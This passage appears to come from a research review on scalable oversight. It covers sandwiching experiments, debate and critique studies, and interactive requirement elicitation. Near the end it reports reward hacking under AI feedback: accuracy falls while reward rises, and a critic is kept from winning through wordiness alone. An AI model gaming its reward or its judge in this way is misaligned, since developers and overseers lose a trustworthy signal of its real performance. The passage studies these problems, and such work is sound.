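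People judged faster than the time limits suggest because they watched the two videos side by side. Each house comparison took about 6.2 minutes, so two and a half hours of feedback would yield about 24 comparisons, four times as many as if people watched two full 12-minute attempts one after the other.

The dataset has no similarity judgements, though, so a diversity metric would need new human labels. It also lists only 11 test worlds per task, so 780 comparisons would use each world about 71 times and would be far from independent. The old comparisons would be outdated as training labels, because most of the agents were clumsy. They would be more useful for checking whether a pretrained judge agrees with people before anyone trains an agent with it.

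### Tasks beyond the raters' skill

Fresh raters can't decide between the methods if they can't recognise good work. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed studying this problem on tasks that experts can still judge. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the result only at the end. The method became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Cotra agreed with a commenter that neither the experts nor their data should be used in training.

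In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version of this experiment with multiple-choice questions. On specialised exam questions, people alone got 57% right and the best version of the model got 66%, while people who could chat with the model got 75%. Experts would be expected to get about 90%. However, the participants saw the correct answer after each question, which showed them when to trust the model, and supervisors of a superhuman system would not have those answers.

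More recent work has tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects outside their expertise. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which the team used to imitate the signal RLHF gets, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

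Even the higher figure is only modestly better than guessing between two answers. The adviser also had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) consider an unfair handicap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they let the adviser defend its own answer. They used AI judges, and code and logic problems with checkable answers. Adding a critic still helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. A single critique brought most of the benefit.

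A fair test could therefore include a version of each human-label method in which people read a critique before they choose. The form of the help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind in which people relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence worked better.

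Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, apply sandwiching to a more open-ended task, specifying the requirements for a new website. Their system asks the user a series of multiple-choice questions before any work starts, and the user can answer "don't know" or "don't care". With GPT-5, the resulting requirements document met 67% of the user's hidden requirements, against 50% after an ordinary conversation. A model played the user in most of these tests, and another model scored the documents. The only real user, a non-expert, completed ten cases, and the documents in those cases also improved as the user answered more questions.

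Zhou and colleagues also trained the system to ask questions that got fewer "don't care" answers, which raised the share of requirements met from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised it to 55.9%, but those rewards would break the rules of a strict sandwiching test because they let the expert's knowledge into the training.

The same rule should apply to deciding when to stop training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge, and used the correct answers only to measure progress. With plain AI feedback, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer, though the team had to limit the critic's length to keep it from winning through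 wordiness alone. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

Comparing only the peaks would make the gap look like two points. But without the answers, a developer couldn't have known when to stop the first run and might have ended up with a much worse model. The experts should therefore check the model that the non-experts would have released.
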